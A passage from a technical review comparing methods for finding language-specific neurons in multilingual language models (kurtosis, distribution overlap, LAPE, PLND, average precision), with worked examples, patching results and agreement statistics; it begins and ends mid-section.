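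3. Compute the kurtosis of each distribution.
4. Normalise the kurtosis values within each layer.
5. Select neurons whose normalised value exceeds a threshold, set to 1.
6. Zero the selected neurons and check whether the target language suffers most.

Kurtosis describes how much of a distribution's variation comes from rare extreme values:

kurtosis = average of (R − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

R is the neuron's relevance on a text, μ is the average of R, and σ is its standard deviation. The fourth power gives great weight to values far from the average. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and distributions with more extreme values, or "heavy tails", have a higher kurtosis.

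The paper is inconsistent about whether it compares languages. Its text describes ranking neurons by their kurtosis in the target language relative to other languages, and a figure highlights those with high values for the target and low values for the rest. But step 5 of the algorithm uses only the target language's values. A neuron with high kurtosis in every language would therefore be selected as specific to each one, a problem PLND shares.

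### Are heavy tails a sign of necessity?

Le and Li reason that a neuron needed for a language will tend to have more concentrated or heavier-tailed relevance in that language. There is reason to doubt this, because the formula subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which discards both how relevant a neuron is and how much its relevance varies in absolute terms.

A neuron whose relevance alternates between 4 and 6 from one French text to the next contributes to every prediction, yet its kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible value. Another neuron, with a relevance of 0.001 on one text in a hundred and zero on the others, has a kurtosis of 98, although it contributes very little.

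In the example with invented neurons, each text has 100 tokens, tokens activate a neuron independently, and every active token adds the same amount of relevance. C is always active and varies slightly around its average, following a bell curve.

| Neuron | Kurtosis, French | Kurtosis, English | Kurtosis, Chinese and Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 | 3.15 | 3.15 |
| B | 3.45 | 22.95 | 22.95 |
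| C | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| D | 3.00 | 3.15 | 3.15 |
| E | 3.15 | 3.15 | 2.99 |

Neuron A, the clearest French neuron, has a slightly lower kurtosis on French than on the other languages. B has by far the highest values, and these occur on English, Chinese and Japanese, where it is active on one token in 2,000. D again ties with A, because kurtosis ignores the difference in size by which relevance had separated them.

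Kurtosis is also sensitive to single texts. If a neuron has the same relevance on 999 texts and a different relevance on the thousandth, its kurtosis is 998. An English neuron could therefore qualify as French because of one English page in the French collection. Under PLND's rule, such a page could exclude a neuron but not make one qualify.

Real relevance is less regular than in this example, and selecting neurons with heavy-tailed relevance has some merit. A neuron that determines the prediction in a few French constructions would have occasional spikes of relevance, and the model would depend on it in those cases. Selecting by kurtosis also leaves out neurons that contribute steadily to everything, such as C, which are a major problem for PLND, so it may work reasonably well as a filter against general-purpose neurons.

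Le and Li treat kurtosis only as a way of finding candidates. They acknowledge as a limitation that other statistics might capture different aspects, and they leave the proof of necessity to step 6. But that step can only reject bad candidates. It can't recover neurons that are always necessary for French, because their steady relevance keeps them off the list. Comparing average relevance between languages would retain them. Under the table's assumptions and with the same output weights as before, A would average 80 on French texts and 5 on the others, while D would average 0.8 and 0.05.

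## Overlap between full activation distributions

The kurtosis that Le and Li use describes how a neuron's values spread within a single language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, published in September 2026, measures how much a neuron's activation distributions for two languages overlap. If a neuron's values on French hardly overlap with its values on any other language, the method links the neuron to French, whether the French values are higher or lower. The method normally uses the gate activation but also works on the gate-up product.

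### Measuring the overlap

The researchers run the model over text in each language and sort a neuron's activations into a histogram with 400 bins, adapted to that neuron's range. Let hₖ(b) be the share of activations in language k that fall into bin b. The overlap between languages k and m is the area that their histograms share:

S(k, m) = min(hₖ(1), hₘ(1)) + min(hₖ(2), hₘ(2)) + …

It runs from 0, when no bin contains values from both languages, to 1, when the histograms are identical. The smaller of two numbers x and y equals (x + y − |x − y|) / 2, and each histogram sums to 1, so

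S(k, m) = 1 − TV(k, m)

where TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two histograms. This gives the overlap a practical meaning. If someone sees a single activation and must guess which of two equally common languages it came from, even the best possible rule errs at a rate of S/2. An overlap of 0.40 therefore means that the best guess is right 80% of the time. For two bell curves of equal width, it corresponds to averages 1.68 standard deviations apart.

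### Splitting the languages into two groups

Seven languages give 21 overlaps per neuron. To turn these into one decision, the method divides the languages into two groups, A and B, so that the largest overlap between them is as small as possible:

score = min over all splits of ( max S(k, m), with k in A and m in B )

There are 63 ways to split seven languages, but a standard clustering procedure called single linkage finds the best one without trying them all:

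1. Treat each language as a group of its own.
2. Merge the two groups that contain the most strongly overlapping pair of languages.
3. Repeat until only two groups remain.
4. Keep the neuron if no overlap between the two groups exceeds a threshold τ.
5. Assign the neuron to the languages in the smaller group.

A neuron is a **single-language neuron** if the smaller group contains one language, and a **multi-language neuron** if it contains two or three. The method therefore finds groups such as Chinese and Japanese from the activations, without anyone naming them in advance.

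A percentile setting determines τ. At the default of 1%, τ is 0.40 in Llama-3.1-8B, and 3,626 of the model's 458,752 neurons pass. Of these, 2,972 are single-language and 654 are multi-language. Two groups are nearly always enough, since only 50 of the 3,626 neurons would allow a further split at the same threshold.

### Scores for the example neurons

Suppose A, B, D and E each have one distribution of values when on and another when off, both the same in every language. The overlap between two languages is then 1 minus the difference between their activation probabilities. For C, suppose the values follow bell curves centered on 3 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5.

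| Neuron | Best split | Largest overlap between groups | Result with τ = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | French / the rest | 0.25 | French |
| B | French / the rest | 0.98 | Rejected |
| C | French / the rest | 0.05 | French |
| D | French / the rest | 0.25 | French |
| E | Chinese, Japanese / English, French | 0.35 | Chinese and Japanese |

Neuron C, which LAPE misses, gets the best score. B fails even without a separate activity floor, because a neuron that is off on 98% of French tokens looks almost the same in every language. E splits the four languages into two equal groups, so the table labels it by the group on which it is more active. An even split can't happen with the study's seven languages.

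D still ties with A. Measuring the gate-up product or even a neuron's contribution to the output would not separate them, because multiplying all of a neuron's values by the same number, such as the length of its output vector, stretches every histogram equally and leaves the overlaps unchanged.

For neurons that are simply on or off, LAPE depends on the ratios between activation rates, while the overlap depends on their differences. With seven languages, a neuron active on 60% of French tokens and 1% of all others has a very low LAPE score of 0.47, but its overlap of 0.41 narrowly fails a threshold of 0.40. A neuron active on 85% of French tokens and 15% of all others has a LAPE score of 1.61, not far below the maximum of 1.95, but passes easily with an overlap of 0.30. The overlap threshold also implies a minimum activation rate, because an on/off neuron can pass only if it is active on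 at least 60% of tokens in one of the two groups. This is stricter than the 51.5% that LAPE required in the largest LLaMA-2. The neuron active on 40% of French tokens and almost nothing else, which LAPE's floor excludes, therefore fails here too.

### Four activation patterns

The single-language neurons that the method finds fall into four patterns:

- **Only the target is positive.** The neuron is mostly above zero on one language and below zero on the rest.
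- **Only the target is negative.** The neuron is mostly below zero on one language and above zero on the rest.
- **All are positive, but the target is shifted.** The neuron is active in every language, with a different range of values in one of them.
- **All are negative, but the target is shifted.** The neuron stays below zero in every language, but its values in one language still stand apart.

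A score based on counting positive activations can identify only the first pattern. In the second, the neuron is active mainly in six languages. If it is active on 80% of tokens in each of them and on 5% in the target language, its LAPE score is 1.83, close to the maximum. In the third, all the activation probabilities are near 100%, so the entropy is at its maximum. In the fourth, they are all near zero, and LAPE's activity floor removes the neuron.

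A different counting rule does not help if it still depends only on the activation's sign. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) uses a baseline that links a neuron to a language if the neuron's activation stays above zero throughout every sentence in that language. Neuron C would pass this test for all four languages.

SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so in the fourth pattern all differences between languages must fit between that value and zero. The neuron's contribution is therefore small unless the up projection is large, but Gerstner and Schütze found clear cases in which such weakly negative values matter.

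SiLU's output also moves back towards zero for strongly negative inputs. Gate inputs of −0.55 and −2.4 both give an activation of about −0.20, so two languages with different inputs can have the same histogram. In a plain block with ReLU, the fourth pattern could not occur, because ReLU sets every negative input to zero. The study covers only gated models with SiLU, so it is unknown how well the method works in other architectures.

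### Damage per neuron

The main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B, a smaller open model, with the same seven languages as the original LAPE study. The researchers mean-patched each language's neurons and measured the rise in loss, which is the average negative log of the probability the model gives the correct token. A rise of 0.69 means this probability has typically halved. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on Wikipedia text. The last column is the share of each language's neurons that are multi-language neurons, which the researchers did not patch in this test.

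| Language | LAPE neurons | Rise in loss | Single-language neurons | Rise in loss | Share of multi-language neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 0.004 | 188 | 1.466 | 28.8% |
| Chinese | 715 | 0.332 | 27 | 0.009 | 93.3% |
| French | 822 | 0.141 | 780 | 1.208 | 20.2% |
| Spanish | 619 | 0.075 | 616 | 1.843 | 26.3% |
| Vietnamese | 442 | 0.918 | 199 | 1.662 | 42.7% |
| Indonesian | 1,057 | 0.336 | 915 | 0.605 | 8.4% |
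| Japanese | 871 | 2.169 | 247 | 1.596 | 60.0% |

On average, patching the single-language neurons raised the loss in the target language by 1.20, compared with 0.57 for the neurons LAPE selected, even though there were about a third fewer single-language neurons. Patching them raised the loss in other languages by only 0.006.

Across the two models and two test collections, Wikipedia and FLORES, the damage per neuron was up to 4.9 times as high as with LAPE. The 4.9 is the ratio of the two methods' averages over the seven languages, with damage per neuron calculated separately for each language. This gives small sets with large effects, such as the English and Vietnamese ones, as much weight as sets several times their size. Dividing total damage by total neurons gives a ratio of 3.3 instead.

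The advantage also depends on the model. In Qwen3-4B, covered in the paper's appendix, the single-language neurons raised the loss by 1.85 on average and the LAPE neurons by 1.61. The calculation that gives 4.9 for Llama-3.1-8B gives only 1.3 for Qwen3-4B. LAPE did slightly more damage in French, Chinese and Japanese, and clearly more in Indonesian. One possible reason is that LAPE's neurons in Qwen3-4B have large positive values on their own languages. For French, they average 2.88, compared with 3.28 for the neurons the overlap method selects. In Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding averages are 0.65 and 1.13, so LAPE misses more of the strongly active French neurons in that model.

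These averages also show that negative activations explain little of the gain for French in Llama-3.1-8B. Only 1% of the single-language French neurons have a negative average on French, and their average on other languages is about −0.03. Most of them probably fit the first pattern, which LAPE can detect in principle. LAPE seems to rank them too low because its ranking depends more on a neuron being nearly inactive on other languages than on it being very active on French.

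### English neurons below zero

Between 63% and 72% of English's single-language neurons have a negative average activation on English, depending on the model. For the other six languages, the share never exceeds 9%. Counting positive activations is therefore far more likely to miss neurons specific to English than those specific to any other language in the study.

The new results suggest that LAPE finds so few English neurons partly because of how it measures activity. In Llama-3.1-8B, the number of English neurons rises from 61 to 188, and patching them does more than 300 times as much damage. But 188 is still well below the numbers for French, Spanish and Indonesian, so two earlier explanations may also be partly right. Tang and colleagues suggested that a dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own, and Zhang and colleagues argued that English neurons look general because other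 languages rely on them too.

Patching LAPE's English neurons also had little effect in a larger model and in one trained specifically for multilingual use. In Llama-3.1-70B, it raised the English loss by 0.23, compared with 1.49 for the single-language neurons. In Aya-23-8B, the increases were 0.004 and 1.835.

The name "English neuron" is somewhat misleading for many of these units. In Llama-3.1-8B, the single-language English neurons average 0.05 on English and 0.69 on the other six languages. A typical one is nearly off for English and active for the others, so "non-English neuron" would describe it just as well. It is labeled "English" only because step 5 always picks the smaller group. The steering experiments support this interpretation, since the neurons with negative averages on English are the ones that help the model switch from English to another language.

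### What Chinese shares with Japanese

Chinese is the main exception to the method's success. In Llama-3.1-8B, it has only 27 single-language neurons, and patching them has almost no effect. The other 376 Chinese neurons, 93.3% of the total, belong to groups with at least one other language. The largest group, Chinese and Japanese, contains 57.6% of all Chinese neurons, and some of the remaining neurons are shared with Vietnamese. The share of multi-language neurons is similarly high in SmolLM3-3B (88.1%) and Qwen3-4B (83.4%).

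Patching the neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese in Llama-3.1-8B raised the loss on Chinese Wikipedia text by 1.24, while patching the 27 Chinese-only neurons raised it by 0.009. Patching LAPE's Chinese set raises the loss more than patching those 27 because LAPE's set includes neurons also used for Japanese. Comparing only single-language neurons therefore understates how well the overlap method finds Chinese neurons.

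The relationship is asymmetric. Japanese has 247 single-language neurons in the same model, about nine times as many as Chinese. The writing systems may explain this, because Japanese combines Chinese characters with two scripts of its own, while most characters in Chinese text also appear in Japanese, in the same or a similar form. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* supports this indirectly. In its experiments, converting text from languages such as Hindi and Chinese into Latin letters led LAPE to select largely different units for the same sentences, with a Jaccard index typically below 0.3 between the original and converted versions. If a language's neurons depend this much on its script, two languages that share a script should share many of them.

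Shared characters can't be the whole explanation. Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet, yet the group of Vietnamese, Chinese and Japanese is among the most frequent in all three models. Tezuka and Inoue found a similar case in LLaMA-3-8B, among the transfer neurons that move a text's representation back towards a particular language. Although modern Korean has its own alphabet, its set had a Jaccard index of 0.37 with the Japanese set, compared with 0.23 for Dutch and 0.26 for Italian. The overlap between Chinese and Japanese also varies between models. Kojima and colleagues found it to be unusually large in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 but not consistently in the other models they tested.

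Other groups also seem to reflect the training data. In Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B, English most often shares neurons with French and Spanish together, but in Qwen3-4B it most often shares them with Chinese, which the researchers attribute to the Qwen model's emphasis on Chinese. In SmolLM3-3B, patching the neurons shared by Vietnamese and Indonesian impaired the model considerably, although these neurons are a small part of each language's total. Neither language is among the six that SmolLM3-3B officially supports, so the model may depend on a few neurons for both.

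### Earlier metrics that use magnitude

The idea that the size of an activation carries information is older than this method. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, studied concepts such as news topics and emotions in four models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B. They worked with the numbers in a layer's output vector instead of feed-forward neurons. For a given concept, these values roughly followed a bell curve, and in the most relevant units the curves for different concepts overlapped little. They assigned each concept a range around its average:

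range = [ μ − τσ, μ + τσ ]

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's values on that concept, and τ sets the width of the range. Changing a unit only when its value fell within the range did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other concepts than switching it off completely. Haider and colleagues used distributions to divide one unit among several concepts, whereas the overlap method uses them to choose neurons.

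Earlier language metrics also used activation magnitude. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) selects neurons by their average and 90th-percentile activation in each language. The correlation ratio of Tezuka and Inoue and average precision (AP) can both find neurons with unusually low values on the target language. There was an early hint that such neurons are important for English. In the smallest XGLM, English was the only one of six languages for which fixing the bottom 1,000 neurons worked better than fixing the top 1,000 (77% of texts were in English, against 62%). BLOOM's English neurons showed the reverse.

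The paper compares its method only with LAPE and the revised score of Zhang and colleagues, both of which count positive activations. Its results therefore show that using the full distribution works better than counting positive activations, but not that overlap works better than AP. Selecting the neurons with the highest and lowest AP would also find neuron C and the neurons whose activations are low only on English. It could also find the neuron active on 40% of French tokens, because AP uses activations averaged over whole texts.

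The main new feature is the automatic search for groups of languages. To find neuron E with AP, a researcher would have to label Chinese and Japanese texts together as the target. Seven languages give only 63 possible targets of one to three languages, so running AP on all of them would be feasible and would provide a much stricter comparison.

Like AP, the overlap method has trouble with intermediate values. The neuron in the earlier example averages 1 on English, 2 on French and 3 on Chinese and Japanese, with the same spread in each language. The overlap method would probably keep this neuron, but its scores would not favour assigning it to French. The French distribution has other distributions on both sides, while the English one has them on only one side, so a split that isolates French can at best tie with one that isolates English.

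## How far the neuron sets agree

If two metrics selected mostly the same neurons for French, the choice between them would hardly matter. Checking the overlap requires a set from each metric, drawn from the same units in the same model, and few published results allow this comparison.

### Incompatible counts

For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, Tang and colleagues count about 352,000 neurons, one per hidden unit, while Kojima and colleagues count 1,359,872. The larger number equals the total number of outputs from seven weight matrices in each of the model's 32 layers:

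| Matrices | Outputs per layer | Outputs in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention (query, key, value, output) | 4 × 4,096 | 524,288 |
| Gate and up projections | 2 × 11,008 | 704,512 |
| Down projection | 4,096 | 131,072 |
| Total | 42,496 | 1,359,872 |

Under this count, each hidden unit appears twice, as a gate output and as an up-projection output, and 48% of the units counted are not hidden units. Tezuka and Inoue describe Kojima's neurons as outputs of the activation function, but the model has only 352,256 of those. PLND counts rows or columns of weight matrices, so it also counts a hidden unit more than once and includes columns of the attention matrices. The 0.13% of neurons that Zhao and colleagues switched off in Vicuna, which has the same dimensions as this LLaMA-2, would therefore be about 460 neurons if only activation outputs are counted and 1,770 under the larger count above.

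The Jaccard index between two methods is also limited when they select from different kinds of units. In this model, LAPE assigns 1,022 neurons to French, while Kojima's method always selects 2,000 units. If those 2,000 were spread evenly over the matrices, about 518 would be gate outputs, the only units that correspond to LAPE's neurons. Even if LAPE had selected all 518, the index would be 518 / (2,000 + 1,022 − 518), or 0.21.

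A fair comparison would rank only the gate outputs. This should be feasible because both teams have published their code and their studies share two models and five languages. But direct comparisons of LAPE's neurons with those chosen by average precision (AP), PLND or sparse probes are hard to find and may not exist. Tang and colleagues compare LAPE with other methods by how much damage deactivating each set causes, and two sets can cause similar damage without containing the same neurons.

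### LAPE and the overlap method

There is a direct comparison between LAPE and the overlap method, in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*. Both methods read the gate activations of the same hidden units, over the same seven languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE selects 4,587 neurons, the overlap method selects 2,972 single-language neurons, and 989 are in both sets. The Jaccard index is

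989 / (4,587 + 2,972 − 989) = 989 / 6,570 = 0.15

LAPE found a third of the neurons in the smaller set. Because the sets differ in size, the index could not have exceeded 0.65 even if LAPE had found all of them.

Two random sets of these sizes would have very few neurons in common. Each of the 2,972 neurons would have a 1% chance of being in the LAPE set, which gives

4,587 × 2,972 / 458,752 ≈ 30 shared neurons

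The real overlap is 33 times as large as the overlap expected between random sets of neurons, partly because both methods select mostly neurons from the last layers. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer as the real sets would be expected to share about 79 neurons, and the real overlap is about 13 times that number.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the model | 458,752 | About 396,000 |
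| LAPE neurons | 4,587 | 3,962 |
| Single-language neurons (overlap method) | 2,972 | 2,254 |
| Neurons in both sets | 989 | 749 |
| Jaccard index | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Expected in both by chance | 30 | 23 |
| Expected by chance, with the same layer counts | 79 | 53 |

The results for SmolLM3-3B are almost the same. Again, a third of the single-language neurons are also LAPE neurons, and the overlap is 33 times what chance would produce, or 14 times after allowing for layers.

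An index of 0.15 is also low compared with the agreement among methods that use full distributions. The researchers replaced histogram overlap with other standard measures of the difference between two distributions. On Llama-3.1-8B, three of these (Jensen–Shannon, squared Hellinger and Kolmogorov–Smirnov) selected sets with a Jaccard index of 0.92 to 0.99 with the original set. The Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far apart the activation values are, gave an index of only 0.47, mainly because it selected more neurons. Its set has 5,603 neurons and must contain about 92% of the original 2,972 to produce that index, while LAPE's set contains 33% of the original neurons. Replacing counts of positive activations with full distributions therefore changes the selected set much more than changing how the distributions are compared.

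### Neurons that serve several languages

The comparison leaves out the 654 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that the overlap method classifies as multi-language. LAPE has no such category, so its set can include a neuron active on both Chinese and Japanese, which the overlap method would put in the excluded group. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from different labels for neurons that both methods find.

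Leaving the 654 multi-language neurons out of the comparison explains at most part of the disagreement. If all of them were also LAPE neurons, including them would raise the number in common to 1,643 and the Jaccard index to 0.25, and if none were, the index would fall to 0.14. At least 2,944 of LAPE's 4,587 neurons are in neither category of the overlap method.

The comparison also simplifies LAPE, which in its original form can assign a neuron to several languages. The comparison's counts for the seven languages add up to exactly 4,587, so each neuron is assigned to only one.

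The revised score of Zhang and colleagues does have a category for neurons that serve several languages, but it puts far more neurons there. In Llama-3.1-8B, it classes 1,814 neurons as language-specific and 2,716 as language-related, so 60% of them serve several languages. Under the overlap method, the share is 18%. The four most common groups also differ in size and order:

| Group | Language-related neurons (revised LAPE) | Multi-language neurons (overlap method) |
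|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Japanese | 407 | 232 |
| French, Spanish | 467 | 129 |
| Indonesian, Vietnamese | 268 | 26 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Vietnamese | 187 | 78 |

For example, suppose a neuron is active on 80% of French tokens, 55% of Spanish tokens and 5% of all others. With a floor of 0.515, the revised score relates it to both French and Spanish if the score is low enough. The overlap method also pairs French and Spanish, but it rejects the neuron altogether because the Spanish distribution overlaps with those of the other languages by 0.50, which is above the threshold of 0.40.

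Methods tend to agree on which languages share neurons. LAPE and the overlap method both find many neurons common to Chinese and Japanese, and Zhao and colleagues report that PLND's sets for French, Spanish and English overlap more than those for unrelated languages. The same study finds less sharing in BLOOMZ than in Vicuna or Mistral. LAPE's counts show a similar pattern, with about 1.2 languages per neuron in BLOOM and 1.4 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, although the BLOOM study included no Japanese neurons that could overlap with the Chinese ones.

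AP does not fit this pattern in the smallest XGLM. The largest overlap there, 93 neurons, is between French and Chinese, while Chinese and Japanese share only 27, not far above the 18 expected by chance. This may be because Kojima and colleagues build each language's set from both the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring neurons. A neuron that scores among the highest for Chinese and among the lowest for French is therefore in both sets, even though it responds to the two languages in opposite ways.

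### Effects of the common and unshared neurons

The paper on the overlap method also tests whether neurons selected by both methods have different effects from those selected by only one. It mean-patches each group and measures the average rise in loss on Wikipedia text.

| Model and group | Neurons | Rise in target language | Rise in other languages | Selectivity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, both methods | 989 | 0.265 | 0.001 | 203 |
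| Llama-3.1-8B, overlap method only | 1,983 | 0.295 | 0.004 | 75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE only | 3,598 | 0.103 | 0.021 | 5 |
| SmolLM3-3B, both methods | 749 | 0.331 | 0.001 | 239 |
| SmolLM3-3B, overlap method only | 1,505 | 0.707 | 0.003 | 204 |
| SmolLM3-3B, LAPE only | 3,213 | 0.150 | 0.049 | 3 |

Neurons that both methods select are the most selective in both models, so agreement between the methods is a useful sign of selectivity. But the exact ratios are sensitive to small errors because the off-target damage is so small. In Llama-3.1-8B, an additional off-target rise of 0.001 would cut the ratio for the common neurons from 203 to about 115. The gap between these neurons and those that only LAPE selects is far too large for an error of that size to explain.

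The simplified labels probably make the LAPE-only neurons look worse than they are. If LAPE labels a neuron Chinese and the model also uses it for Japanese, any harm to Japanese counts as off-target damage. The overlap method avoids this penalty by moving such neurons to the multi-language category. But at most 654 of the 3,598 LAPE-only neurons in Llama-3.1-8B can be of this kind, and the group's on-target damage per neuron is also low, at about a ninth of the figure for the common neurons.

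The groups also depend on one another. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the common neurons raises the loss by 0.265 and patching the overlap-only neurons raises it by 0.295, but patching both together raises it by 1.20, more than twice the sum of 0.56. This is probably because each group can partly make up for the loss of the other. The LAPE-only neurons also matter more than their separate result suggests, since patching them along with the common neurons increases the loss by 0.57 instead of 0.265. Keeping only the neurons on which both methods agree would therefore give a very selective set but miss most of the neurons a language depends on.

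### The disagreement over English

The methods disagree most about English, starting with the number of neurons it has.

| Method and model | English neurons | Range for the other languages |
|---|---|---|
| LAPE, LLaMA-2 (7 billion parameters) | 95 | 582 to 1,068 |
| LAPE, Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | 442 to 1,057 |
| Overlap method, single-language only, Llama-3.1-8B | 188 | 27 to 915 |
| Overlap method, all neurons, Llama-3.1-8B | 264 | 347 to 999 |
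| AP, all models | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| PLND, Vicuna and Mistral | Largest set | Smaller sets |

English has the fewest neurons under LAPE. It also has the fewest under the overlap method in Llama-3.1-8B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B once the multi-language neurons are included. AP can't be used to rank languages this way because Kojima and colleagues fixed the number of neurons per language in advance.

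PLND gives the opposite result, with English having the most neurons. Zhao and colleagues infer this from the overlaps between languages. If the neurons that English and Spanish share are a smaller fraction of the English set than of the Spanish set, the English set must be larger. This is striking because English had by far the most texts, which made PLND's "every text" rule hardest for English neurons to meet.

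PLND and LAPE can classify the same neuron differently without either being wrong, because PLND uses the size of the neuron's score in each language and LAPE uses how often the neuron is active. Suppose a neuron's PLND score is always 6 on English texts and 4 on Spanish ones, and the threshold is 5. PLND assigns the neuron to English only, but if it is active equally often in both languages, LAPE treats it as general. A model trained mostly on English could easily have many neurons that respond to every language but somewhat more strongly to English.

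The two methods would also disagree about the English neurons that the overlap method adds. Most have a negative average activation on English, usually close to zero. Such a neuron contributes little to the layer's output on English text, so PLND would seldom assign it to English and might assign it to the other six languages instead. LAPE would not select it because it is active in too many languages, while AP could place it among the lowest-scoring neurons for English. The four methods could therefore classify the same neuron differently even if all of them measured it correctly.

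### Agreement on layers

The methods agree much better on where language-specific neurons are than on which neurons they are. In Llama-3.1-8B, both LAPE and the overlap method find the most neurons in the 29th of 32 layers. To give the two sets the same distribution over layers, only about 21% of the neurons in one of them would have to move to a different layer. Even the neurons that only one method selects follow the same broad pattern:

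| Layers | All LAPE neurons | All single-language neurons | LAPE only | Overlap method only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 3% | 4% | 3% | 5% |
| 5–16 | 6% | 3% | 7% | 3% |
| 17–24 | 24% | 12% | 25% | 9% |
| 25–32 | 67% | 80% | 65% | 84% |

The last two columns have no neurons in common, so similar layer profiles are weak evidence that two methods have found the same thing. The similarity may only show that activations in the late layers differ more between languages, which almost any metric would detect.

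The revised LAPE score and the overlap method also agree that the final layer has more neurons that serve several languages than any other layer. It contains 504 of the 2,716 such neurons found with the revised score and 166 of the 654 found with the overlap method.

The share of language-specific neurons in the early layers varies more between models than between these metrics. The first layer contains 23% of LAPE's assignments in LLaMA-2 7B, but less than 1% of LAPE's neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The usual description of language-specific neurons as concentrated at both ends of a model therefore fits LLaMA-2 7B much better than Llama-3.1-8B.

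AP and LAPE find language-specific neurons in broadly similar layers of LLaMA-2. Kojima and colleagues report that most neurons at either end of the AP ranking are in the first and last few layers. In the 7-billion-parameter version, about a quarter of the neurons that LAPE identifies for French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese are in the first two layers.

Tezuka and Inoue found the same general pattern with the correlation ratio, although they measured the gate-up product instead of the gate activation. Neurons whose values were more strongly associated with one language were more likely to be in the first or last layers.

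PLND is the main exception. In Mistral, Zhao and colleagues found that the number of language-specific neurons drops in the middle layers for the attention modules but stays roughly constant across layers for the feed-forward blocks. LAPE and the overlap method examine only feed-forward neurons, so PLND's results differ from theirs in the only part of the model that all three cover. This could be because PLND does not contrast languages, so it also selects middle-layer neurons that contribute strongly to every language.

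## Sensitivity to thresholds, texts and the choice of languages

Two researchers can apply the same metric to the same model and identify different neurons as language-specific, because the result depends on the cut-off, languages and text they choose. In a gated block, it also depends on where they measure the neuron's activation.

### Cut-offs

LAPE has two thresholds, its activity floor and its 1% quota. The floor is a percentile, so its value changes with the model. Tang and colleagues also tried a fixed rule that counts a neuron as specific to a language if it is active on more than 95% of that language's tokens. In LLaMA-2, switching off the neurons chosen this way produced no clear pattern by language, probably because always-active neurons such as C meet the 95% threshold for every language.

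Raising the quota from 0 to 10% in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, and switching off the French neurons at each step, increased perplexity significantly on French and much less on the other languages, except Spanish. Neurons well outside the lowest 1% therefore seem to matter mainly for French and related languages, which makes the 1% cutoff a convention rather than a natural boundary.

*Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) applied LAPE to 21 languages in four recent models and compared quotas from 1% to 5%. The table gives its counts for some languages in Llama-3.1-8B, with each language's rank among the 21.

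| Language | Neurons at 1% | Neurons at 5% | Rank at 1% | Rank at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan | 1,492 | 5,687 | 1 | 1 |
| Hindi | 781 | 3,199 | 2 | 6 |
| Maltese | 617 | 5,043 | 5 | 2 |
| Korean | 556 | 1,484 | 6 | 20 |
| Danish | 431 | 3,344 | 10 | 4 |
| French | 269 | 1,786 | 20 | 17 |
| English | 61 | 151 | 21 | 21 |

Korean falls from sixth place to twentieth, while Danish rises from tenth to fourth. A likely reason is that Korean has its own alphabet and no close relative among the 21 languages. Many of its neurons would then be active only on Korean and have very low entropy, so they would already qualify at 1%. Danish shares many neurons with Swedish and Norwegian. A neuron equally active in these three languages and inactive in the others has an entropy of 1.10 nats, so it may qualify only under a larger quota, where it counts for all three.

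Gurgurov and colleagues' finding that languages in non-Latin scripts have notably more neurons depends on the choice of quota. At 1%, these languages average 706 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 390 for the Latin-script languages other than English. At 5%, they average slightly fewer, 2,629 compared with 2,793. In Aya-Expanse-8B, a model built for multilingual use, the non-Latin languages have more neurons at both quotas, but the ratio falls from 2.5 at 1% to 1.2 at 5%. English, by contrast, has the fewest neurons in all four models at every quota from 1% to 5%.

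Larger sets also make it easier to change the output language. Gurgurov and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B six simple questions in each of the 21 languages. They switched off the neurons for the language of the question and raised the activations of another language's neurons by their average in that language. The model answered in the chosen language 42% of the time with a quota of 1% and 55% with a quota of 5%, although the step from 4% to 5% added less than one point. When they replaced the activations with the average instead of adding it, the success rate levelled off at about 43% from a quota of 3%. The best quota therefore depends partly on how the researcher changes the activations.

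For the overlap method, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* sets the cut-off as a percentile P of the overlap values, by default 1%. Between 0.2% and 1%, the selectivity ratio fell steadily as P rose, but it stayed above LAPE's at every step when LAPE selected the same number of neurons. The researchers extended the test to 5% in SmolLM3-3B, this time with single-language and multi-language neurons together:

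| P | Neurons | Rise in loss, target languages | Rise in loss, other languages | Selectivity ratio | LAPE's ratio, same number of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 3,885 | 0.403 | 0.003 | 145.8 | 10.3 |
| 3% | 7,336 | 0.322 | 0.004 | 88.7 | 9.8 |
| 5% | 12,444 | 0.294 | 0.004 | 69.4 | 8.1 |

Whether a particular neuron counts as language-specific depends heavily on the percentile P, since the method's ratio halves between 1.5% and 5% and the set of neurons more than triples in size. The paper's conclusion that nothing important depends on the percentile does hold for the comparison with LAPE, whose ratio is about 9 to 14 times lower throughout.

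Target-language damage fell mostly because of how it was averaged. A higher P admits more groups of three languages, most of which have little effect, and the average weights every group equally. For the single-language neurons alone, the damage rose from 1.47 to 1.64.

### The languages in the comparison

Suppose a neuron is active on 70% of Portuguese tokens and on 5% of English, Chinese and Japanese tokens. Its LAPE score depends on which other languages the researcher includes:

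| Languages compared with Portuguese | LAPE (nats) |
|---|---|
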